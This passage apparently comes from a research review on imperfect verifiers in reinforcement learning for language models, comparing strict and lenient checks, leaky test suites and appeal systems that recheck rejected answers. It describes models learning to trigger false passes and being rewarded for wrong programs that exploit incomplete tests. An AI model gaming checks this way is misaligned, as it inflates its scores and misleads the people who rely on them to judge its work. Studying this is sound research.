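Whether it is better for a check to be too strict or too lenient depends on the kind of error. Egashira and colleagues' results favour a strict check when the model can learn to trigger false passes. The difference is smaller when errors are random. In one coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, two equally informative checkers led to scores of 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for a clean checker. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good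 Enough* cautions that its results don't show that false passes are worse in general.

Even a false pass that a model can exploit doesn't always do much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky (2026)* points out that an incomplete set of program tests rewards the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out as random noise would. But Gupta and Joshi summarise a study in which such tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points and left accuracy on other problems essentially unchanged.

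Rechecking can correct either error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers (2025)* describes an appeals system in which a small judge model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejected. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, repairing false fails raised accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. Appeals can recover good answers, but the second grader may also pass bad ones.

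A strict gate leaves few passes to recheck. In the example with a 2% success rate, the check passes fewer than 4% of responses, so a stronger judge could review every rewarded response with a small fraction of the work of grading them all. This would remove many of the false passes but would not recover any good answers that the first check had failed.
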